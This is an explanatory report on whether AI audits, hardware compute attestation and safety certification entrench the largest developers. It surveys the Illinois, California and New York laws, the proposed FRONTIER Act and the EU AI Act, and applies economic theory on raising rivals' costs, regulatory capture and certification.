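# Do AI verification and attestation regimes entrench the largest developers?

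## What are audits, compute attestation and safety certification?

A verification regime is a set of rules under which someone other than the developer checks claims about an AI model, the company that built it or the computing hardware behind it. Banks, drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have worked under similar regimes for decades, but AI developers mostly have not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025, outside testing of the most capable ("frontier") AI was scattered and mostly voluntary, and rigorous auditing did not yet exist. Since then, one American state has become the first to require audits, and private firms have begun to sell safety certificates for AI products.

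The worry is that only the largest developers can easily afford these checks, so rules meant to make AI safer would also shelter them from competition. How justified this worry is depends on the kind of check, what happens to a firm that lacks it, and how the market would have developed without these checks.

### The three instruments

An audit is an outside examination of whether a developer or a model meets stated requirements, and it ends in a report. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, made Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework describing how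 it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Each year it must also hire a third party to check whether it has met the Act's requirements for that framework, including the duty to follow it. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist on reading-room conditions that limit notes and copies. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the firm's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, but the Act does not take an unaudited model off the market.

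Auditors largely measure a developer against its own written framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The Act requires a framework to address ten topics, but a developer that promises little in it has less to prove.

Other audits go much deeper. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice. One of the first examples they give is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and expect costs to rise with each level. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a game-theory paper on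 incentives for auditors, separates audits of procedures from technical audits, which look for ways a system can fail, and notes that technical audits can be extremely expensive. How much audits burden small firms therefore depends on the kind of audit.

Who conducts an audit also matters. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and divides every audit into three jobs: writing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Any of these jobs can go to a government body, an auditor appointed by the government, an auditor selected by the audited firm, or the firm's own staff. Illinois lets the developer select and pay its auditor but forbids fees that depend on the result.

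Compute attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from hardware about what it is, where it is or what it has run. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, supports a limited version. A customer who rents the chip can request a report on its firmware, and the chip signs the report with a key that Nvidia built into it. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the report with values Nvidia publishes. The only consequence of a mismatch is that the customer keeps its confidential data off the machine, because this is a private arrangement between a buyer and a supplier.

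Proposals for AI governance would require hardware to do more. Brundage and colleagues mention research on chips that could confirm that a training run stayed under a compute limit without revealing the developer's secrets. If a government required such proof, a developer whose chips could not produce it would have none to submit, however careful its work had been.

Certification is a formal finding that a product or firm meets a standard, usually shown by a certificate or seal. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also insures such agents, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, an audit firm that collects evidence for the certification, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests every quarter. Sensiba,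 another audit firm that does this work, also sends its report to the underwriting company for the final decision. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for accountants, announced in May 2026 that it was the first in its product category to be certified. No law requires AIUC-1, so a vendor can sell without it but may lose customers who look for certified suppliers. Those customers have been able to check a public registry since June 2026, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body for computer security, added the certificate to its listings.

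Audits and certificates are easy to confuse because they often come together. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, treats an audit as a way of gathering evidence and a certificate as a statement that an independent body issues based on evidence. The Illinois auditor reports what it found, good or bad, while a certifier either grants or withholds a certificate. The primer also uses "attestation" for any formal statement that something meets requirements, whereas compute attestation refers only to statements signed by hardware.

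### From a signature to a licence

The same test can be a formality or a barrier, depending on what a firm is allowed to do before passing it. The possibilities form a scale.

Self-attestation is the lightest form, in which a firm signs a statement that it complies and no outsider checks it. Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) reports that NIST advised US federal agencies to accept self-attestation from software vendors unless the risk called for more. A new firm can sign such a statement about as easily as a very large one can. But these statements can be unreliable. By then, the US Defense Department had already found its contractors' self-attestations untrustworthy and had started a programme of third-party checks. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration suitable where a failure would do little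 harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it afterwards.

Certification can also be voluntary. Independent certifiers check products for ENERGY STAR, the American label for efficient appliances, but a manufacturer may sell without the label. In practice, companies may still need a certificate that is voluntary in principle. ISO, the international standards body, notes that in some industries certification is a contractual or legal requirement. A start-up has no real choice if every large customer demands a certificate. Governments can also pressure companies to get certified. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a proposal from an American policy nonprofit, would have states authorise independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI companies which apply. A state could then give certified companies some protection from lawsuits, while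 uncertified competitors would keep the full legal risk.

A mandatory audit is stricter. Every developer the rule covers must pay for one, but it can keep selling while the auditor works. Illinois also adds a requirement that is closer to registration than to a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official judges the model's safety before release.

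A licence is the heaviest requirement, because a product cannot lawfully reach customers without one. American drug makers need approval before they sell a medicine, and makers of radio transmitters need a certificate from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved. Waiting for approval also costs money. Imagine a start-up that has $60 million, spends $5 million a month and has no revenue until release. It would spend half its money during a six-month review, not counting any fees. A large developer would keep earning from its older models during those six months, and might even gain from the start-up's absence.

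### What entrenchment means and how one would measure it

Entrenchment here means a lasting gain in the leading firms' market position caused by a rule. It does not include growth that comes from customers preferring a firm's models, or a gain that lasts a single quarter while competitors finish their compliance paperwork.

Researchers can measure entrenchment by counting the developers that enter and leave the market, although this count excludes founders who read the rules and never start a company. They can also track market shares and compare prices with their earlier trend, since a rule could keep prices higher than they would otherwise be even while better technology lowers them. Comparing large and small firms' time to market, the gap between finishing a model and releasing it, is perhaps the most direct way to measure the effect of a licensing rule.

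For market shares economists commonly use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all firms in a market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* works through a market of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Suppose one of the 20 per cent firms leaves the market and the two leaders divide its customers equally. The shares become 40, 40 and 20, and the index rises to 1,600 + 1,600 + 400 = 3,600. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. In such a market they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power, so a rise of 1,000 is very large.

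The HHI does not register changes in which firms lead a market. If a newcomer drove out one of the original 30 per cent firms and took its whole share, the HHI would stay at 2,600, even though displacing a leader is the opposite of entrenchment. The result also depends on how the market is defined, because the HHI is calculated from firms' shares of that market, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, may have many users and bring its developer no revenue. An index based on sales would leave those users out and could make the market look more concentrated than it is.

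Even a perfect measurement of concentration would not identify its cause. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise, and both can keep the number of competitors small even without regulation. A rule's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the HHI rises from 2,600 to 3,600 after an audit law, but the rising cost of computing would have pushed it to 3,500 anyway, the law is responsible for 100 points, not 1,000. A market may also become less concentrated after a law and still be more concentrated than it would have been without it.

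To measure a rule's effect, researchers usually look for a comparison group, for example firms just below a size threshold or states without the rule. This will be hard for AI, because a developer sells much the same model everywhere and tends to extend a practice adopted for one state to all its business. The Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, so it cannot have caused the concentration of the AI market in 2026, except to the extent that developers have already changed their plans in expectation of it.

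### Who might be harmed

"Smaller developers" covers firms with different problems. Smaller frontier developers train their own large models with a fraction of the leaders' income. They would pay for an audit directly, either because a law covers them or because customers ask for the same report the big firms can show.

Brundage and colleagues leave start-ups that build on others' models outside their auditing proposal, but argue that an audit of such a start-up is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. This could help start-ups while steering them towards suppliers that can afford to be audited. If those suppliers are the largest developers, this would harm their smaller rivals.

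Once people download and alter an open-weight model, its developer no longer controls the version in use, so repeated tests of one supervised product lose much of their meaning. Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing scheme for models whose weights stay private, and they say that only part of it applies to open-weight models. Small cloud firms rent out computing hardware and may train no models at all, so audits of developers would hardly affect them. A compute-attestation rule could affect them, however, if their older chips cannot sign the required statements or if they lack the staff to run the system.

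### The claim and the counterclaim

Those who expect entrenchment point to fixed compliance costs, which do not grow in proportion to a firm's output. A safety team, an annual audit or a legal department takes a larger share of revenue at a firm with few sales. Fathom warns that diverting resources to compliance with conflicting state laws could be fatal to small developers, which lack the lawyers that the biggest technology companies can pay for. (Fathom uses this point to argue for its own certification scheme, so it evidently does not think every form of verification has this effect.) According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. Ferguson was speaking of regulation in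 general, and a company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence of the rule's effect on its competitors.

The counterclaim is that audits can help small developers compete, because customers cannot see for themselves how safe a model is. A careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one while spending less on precautions, and customers who cannot tell them apart may fall back on the names they know. Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a credible audit lets a developer prove its quality and win contracts, above all with governments and regulated industries. An unknown firm would seem to have the most to gain from that, since a famous one already enjoys some trust. Rules can also place the burden on the leaders alone, as Illinois does by requiring audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument needs some caution,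 because several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess or certify AI, including METR and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The paper also concedes that auditing will always cost something and that developers who volunteer for it may lose ground to those who do not. A small firm therefore gains only if the trust it wins brings in more money than the audit costs.

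## Which developers do the rules cover?

Few companies need an outside audit under the American laws and bills on frontier AI, because most of these rules combine two tests. The compute test is based on the number of operations used to train a model, and the size test is based on the developer's revenue or spending. A developer that meets only the compute test usually has to publish information about its models, but it needs an outside auditor only if it also meets the size test. The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for its main duties, and its requirements for "high-risk" products depend on what the product does, so they apply to small companies too.

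### Three states, one audit duty

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The three laws share nearly the same definitions and thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In all three, a company that passes 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and one that also passes $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only Illinois also requires them to hire an auditor.

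California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Law firms describe the New York law differently. Skadden lists an additional New York test of more than $100 million in compute costs, and a definition of catastrophic risk that starts at 100 people rather than 50. Those figures match the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine follows the amended text and gives New York the same thresholds as California, which is probably the better guide to what developers will face in January 2027.

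The Illinois duties take effect in two steps. From January 1, 2027, a large developer needs the disclosure statement described earlier and pays a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day. The text the Illinois General Assembly passed gives no separate start date for the reports on new models, so these also begin when the Act takes effect. The framework and the yearly audit follow on January 1, 2028. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a developer that earns $520 million in 2027 counts as large in 2028 even if its sales then fall.

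Frontier developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. Illinois requires them to publish basic information with each new model, such as its release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. They can put this information in a model card, a descriptive document that many developers already release. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days, according to Skadden) and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. However, the Act's fines apply only to large developers.

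Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, so a research laboratory that belongs to a large company cannot avoid the audit by having no sales of its own. An independent start-up with $4 billion from investors and no sales is exempt, however large its models are. The compute test adds later fine-tuning to the original training run, but the Act does not make clear whether a firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model becomes a frontier developer.

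In practice, the laws also reach developers outside the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to work as a national standard because the companies that build frontier models release them across the country. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. California and New York have similar provisions without the audit condition.

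A few state laws have no comparable size test. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to a draft federal law from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, points out that AB 2013 covers start-ups and open-source developers as well as the leading laboratories. Another California law, SB 942, requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Both laws add paperwork, but neither creates a verification regime, because neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

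### Designated auditors in California

California has also begun to set rules for AI auditors. The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements, and must consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. As in Illinois, an auditor's fee may not depend on the result. AB 1405, which the governor signed the same month, sets up a registry of AI auditors.

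SB 813 places no duty on developers. It states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. It also has no compute or revenue threshold, so a company with ten employees can seek an assessment under the same law as Google.

A developer that volunteers gets only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Under an earlier version, according to the summaries of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have pushed developers towards certification, much as Fathom's proposed protection from lawsuits would. The final law puts far less pressure on them, although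 customers or insurers may still ask for an assessment.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The most demanding American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill in Congress that would sort frontier developers into three tiers and add requirements at each step. All of them build models using more than 10^26 operations. The tiers depend on revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and a developer must meet both thresholds to move up.

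Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would also publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit. It would have to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department, much as in Illinois. A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would do all of this and also retain a federally licensed IVO.

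The bill uses the phrase "large frontier developer" differently from the state laws, and the two groups would not match. Consider three imaginary companies that have each trained a frontier model:

- Company A earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. It needs an audit in Illinois, but not under the federal bill, because its spending is below $1 billion.
- Company B earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion. It falls under the federal audit duty and outside the Illinois one.
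- Company C has spent $4 billion and has no revenue. Neither rule requires it to hire an auditor.

The federal revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of the Illinois threshold. Small firms would be exempt mainly because of the spending requirement. That requirement would exclude many start-ups, but it would cover a well-funded challenger long before its sales approached those of the leaders.

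The yearly auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework, as in Illinois, while an IVO would judge whether that framework and the developer's safety measures are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses the model only internally.

At least every six months, the IVO would report its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to file a response with the Commerce Department and publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to issue an extra report within seven days. Only the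 top tier would be subject to this process, which is closer to continuous supervision than to an annual inspection.

The bill does not make the release of a model conditional on the audit or the IVO's assessment. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's power would cover developers in all three tiers, including small frontier developers, which would be exempt from audits.

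Fines would be higher than in Illinois. A violation of the reporting or audit rules could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day delay could in theory cost $30 million. The penalty for reporting failures would apply to every frontier developer, including the smallest.

Large developers would need a framework and their first audit one year after the bill became law, or 90 days after reaching the size threshold if that came later. The top tier's extra duty, the IVO requirement, would begin one year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client, again with 90 days for firms that qualified later. It would never start if no suitable organisation obtained a licence.

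The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years to decide whether an increase is warranted, and the review must consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which would be a reason to lower the compute threshold if the aim is to cover dangerous models.

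*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone measure drawn from an earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the new bill's sponsors, the earlier draft would have required every large frontier developer to retain a licensed IVO. The new bill requires this only of the very large ones. The earlier draft would also have overridden state laws aimed at model development, including California's AB 2013, for three years. That would have freed start-ups and open-source developers from California's training-data summaries while keeping federal duties on the frontier companies.

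The bill is still a proposal. The legislative tracker LegiScan, in *US HB9925* (2026), shows that it was introduced on July 23, 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

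### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers two partly overlapping groups of companies. One group is providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2, 2025, these providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

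A general-purpose model falls under stricter rules if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its provider must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. There is no revenue test, so a developer with few sales has the same basic duties as Google if its model exceeds the threshold. The Act is broader than the Illinois law but less demanding in one respect, because it does not require these providers to have a yearly independent audit.

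High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or controlling safety functions in machinery. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. American audits are not a condition of sale. For most of the listed uses, the provider performs the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for many products that already needed third-party approval, such as certain medical devices. A start-up that sells hiring software can therefore face requirements that do not apply to the frontier laboratory whose model it uses.

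The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these duties. Rules for the listed uses, originally due in August 2026, now start on December 2, 2027. Rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate start on August 2, 2028.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million a year | Risk framework, model reports, incident reports; no audit | January 1, 2026 |
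| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds | Similar disclosures; no audit | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | An auditor applies for designation | State designation as an IVO; no duty on developers | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
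| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers (bill) | Model above 10^26 operations | Model reports and incident reports | No separate date for model reports; incident-reporting system within 180 days of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, large (bill) | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Adds a risk framework and yearly audit | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, very large (bill) | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Adds a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months | One year after the first suitable IVO receives a licence |
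| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | General-purpose model; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for the largest models | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Sensitive use or safety function | Conformity assessment before sale | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

### How many firms does each tier contain?

No government has published a list of covered developers. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but developers don't have to file until 2027. Until then, any count of covered developers depends on public revenue figures and outside estimates of training compute, which developers seldom disclose.

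Some models already exceed the American laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had passed it, and the leading developers have trained larger models since. Some published accounts wrongly claim that no model exceeds the threshold, which would mean the laws regulate nobody.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the clearest cases for the Illinois audit. Each builds frontier models and has revenue far above $500 million a year, counting that of its parent company, SpaceX, in xAI's case. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test and have the computing power to train such models, so they are probably covered too. That makes four fairly certain American companies and perhaps seven in total. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba could also be covered if they train above the threshold and offer their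 models in the United States.

The same seven companies probably make up most of the federal bill's very large tier. They are big enough to pass $5 billion in revenue over three years, and they likely spend $10 billion over the same period to build AI at this scale. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies". That description seems right for the IVO requirement.

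The middle tier would hold developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI but do not meet one of the top tier's tests. These developers are harder to name. The French developer Mistral is a plausible candidate if it trains a model above 10^26 operations and sells it in the United States. Middle-tier companies are especially relevant to the question of entrenchment because they would pay for the same kind of yearly audit as the leaders while earning much less.

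A company could also cross the compute threshold and stay in the lowest tier. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a good deal, but a careful developer could stay below $1 billion over three years. It would have to report on its models and incidents but would not need an audit. Few companies seem to be in that position today. As chips become cheaper, more developers will be able to afford such a run without meeting the spending test, so the lowest tier should grow unless officials raise the compute threshold.

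## Why would verification favour large developers, and when would it not?

Suppose an outside audit costs $2 million a year. That would be 10 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $20 million, 0.4 per cent for one at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and 0.01 per cent for one with sales of $20 billion. Economic theory gives several reasons to expect this gap to help the largest firms. It also gives reasons to expect audits to help smaller firms, because an audit may be the only way for an unknown firm to convince customers that its model is safe.

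### Fixed costs and delay

An audit fee is mostly a fixed cost, since it does not rise with each extra customer. A developer that stays in business therefore has little reason to raise its prices because of the fee. The fee matters when a developer is deciding whether to enter or stay in the market. The 10 per cent burden strengthens the leaders if the small developer closes, sells itself to one of them, never starts, or cuts research that would have made it a serious competitor. If it pays the fee out of its owners' profits and otherwise carries on as before, the leaders gain nothing.

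Some verification costs grow with the size of the firm. An auditor has more to examine at a company with ten models and thousands of staff than at one with a single model and forty staff. But a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend the same share of it on verification as one with $20 million only if its bill were a thousand times larger.

Delay is a separate cost, and it hurts start-ups with no older models to sell most. If a model can compete for about twelve months before better ones replace it, a four-month review before release removes a third of its earning time. A voluntary certificate can cause the same delay as a licence if customers refuse to sign contracts until the developer has it.

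### Gaining from a rule that one also has to obey

A large firm can spend money on compliance and still come out ahead. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit immediately by raising its rivals' costs, because rivals with higher costs sell less even if they stay in the market. A mandatory product standard, one of their examples, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. By contrast, a firm that sells below cost to drive rivals out loses money at once, and the largest firm loses it fastest.

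In this model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. Raising the small firms' costs is profitable for the dominant firm if the price at which it can sell its old quantity rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $3 to the cost of each unit at the small firms and 50 cents at the dominant one. If the small firms cut back and the market price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns $1.50 more per unit. If the price rises by only 30 cents, it earns 20 cents less per unit. The price rises less when customers have good alternatives, so a free open-weight model that did the same job would limit what a leading AI developer could gain from such a rule.

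The strategy works here because the burden is unequal, which can happen even when a rule is worded the same for everyone. Salop and Scheffman cite an American case in which an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small firms that relied on labour more than it hurt large firms that relied on machines.

Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (2015) showed that a firm can profit from a rise in everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or somewhat more, provided that the rise drives a competitor out. Fewer firms then share the market, and they compete less fiercely. The paper treats compliance costs as a leading example.

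Hviid and Olczak reason that a rival would quit, rather than the firm that raised the costs, because a firm planning to leave would have had no motive to raise costs first. Rivals can therefore infer that the firm that raised them means to stay. In a two-firm version of the model, even the less efficient firm can push out the other if the efficiency gap is small. Hviid and Olczak advise officials to remember this when companies support costly rules, seemingly against their own interests.

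Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a cash subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, while limits on entry keep the gains among existing firms. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and that regulation would often also slow the growth of new firms.

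Stigler also found signs that commercial rivalry shaped apparently technical rules. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. The limits tended to be looser where the average rail journey was long and trucks were less of a threat. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Road damage cannot explain that difference. But states with better roads did allow heavier trucks, so public concerns also influenced the limits.

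Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article, now treated as the origin of the idea of "regulatory capture", never uses the phrase. Stigler's article also describes limits on what large firms can get from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than their sales alone would give them. When the United States rationed oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, against 3.8 per cent for the largest. Powerful outsiders can also demand concessions, and official procedures cost money. Stigler cites a finding that federal reviews and their delays made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 per cent more expensive than gas sold within a state.

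Later economists have mostly accepted Stigler's insight but made his rule less absolute. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that private interests often distort regulation but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, notes that a rule can improve safety and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). His examples are drug approval and the American banking rules of 2010, whose costs large firms could bear more easily than small ones. An AI audit could likewise reduce both the risk of a catastrophe and the number of developers.

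### When a certificate helps an unknown firm

The case for certification starts with customers who cannot judge what they are buying. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this can destroy a market. In a simplified version of his example, owners value their used cars at anything from nothing to $2, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could see the quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. When they cannot, and the price is $1, only owners who value their cars at less than $1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 50 cents to its owner and 75 cents to a buyer, so nobody pays $1. Lowering the price does not help, because the average car on offer is always worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, and no cars are sold.

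AI customers can try a model before paying much for it. A trial will show whether the model writes good code, but it is much less likely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses, or how well the developer protects the model from theft.

Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Brand names favour existing firms, which can put a trusted name on a new product. In Akerlof's account, people who wanted to start a factory or plantation in South Asia would approach an established managing agency because its reputation reassured investors. Agencies known for honest dealing could charge extra because there were few of them, and Akerlof warned that institutions like these can concentrate power. An independent certificate could provide some of the same reassurance without making a new firm depend on an established one.

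A good reputation is also expensive to build. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) models a market in which high-quality goods sell for more than they cost to make. The extra income repays firms for building a reputation and discourages them from cutting quality for a quick gain. A newcomer has to build its reputation before it can charge the higher price. A minimum quality standard can reduce this handicap. It limits how far a firm can cut quality, so the firm has less to gain from cheating and customers need less of a track record to trust it.

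Reputation can also protect a leading firm in its dealings with suppliers. Choi and Peitz describe a market in which suppliers of uncertain quality charge a well-known firm less because being chosen by it is proof that they are good. This discount can help the firm hold off a more efficient newcomer. If an independent certifier could provide that proof, suppliers would have less reason to offer the discount.

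However, a voluntary certificate can harm firms that do not have one. When sellers choose whether to seek certification, buyers treat a missing certificate as a sign that the seller has something to hide, as Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain. A careful start-up that cannot afford the fee will then look like a careless one, whereas before the certificate existed, buyers would have assumed its product was of average quality.

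The certificate must also be harder for careless firms to obtain than for careful ones, or it carries no information. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that must meet a visible requirement, such as documentation, before a customer will buy. The vendor does only the minimum to meet that requirement, and how much it does on less visible safety work depends on how likely someone is to detect a problem. Customers with high switching costs have less reason to look for problems. In a worked example, a system would do harm with a probability of 60 per cent if the vendor took no precautions. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor's precautions reduce this only to 37 per cent. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audit rights reduces it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but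 the reasoning suggests that a certificate based on paperwork could add to a small developer's expenses while earning it very little extra trust.

### Who sets the standard, and who sells the certificate

A government can go further than certification and ban products below a minimum standard. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, Leland (1979) found that such standards can make society better off when customers cannot judge quality, though they are generally not ideal. But Leland also found that a profession which sets its own standard will probably set it too high. The standard keeps some sellers out, which lets members who already meet it charge more and leaves the excluded sellers and their would-be customers worse off. On this theory, tests written by the leading AI developers would require something close to what those developers already do.

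Metzger, in a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that quality can deteriorate in markets of this kind but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. Some of Leland's more favourable results for licensing failed under different assumptions about suppliers' costs. A "lemons" problem alone therefore does not justify licensing. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of Leland's paper, he acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. A certificate informs customers and still lets them buy the cheaper, uncertified product.

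Certification can reveal little when there is only one certifier. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns each seller's quality and decides how much to reveal. A monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a seller meets a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

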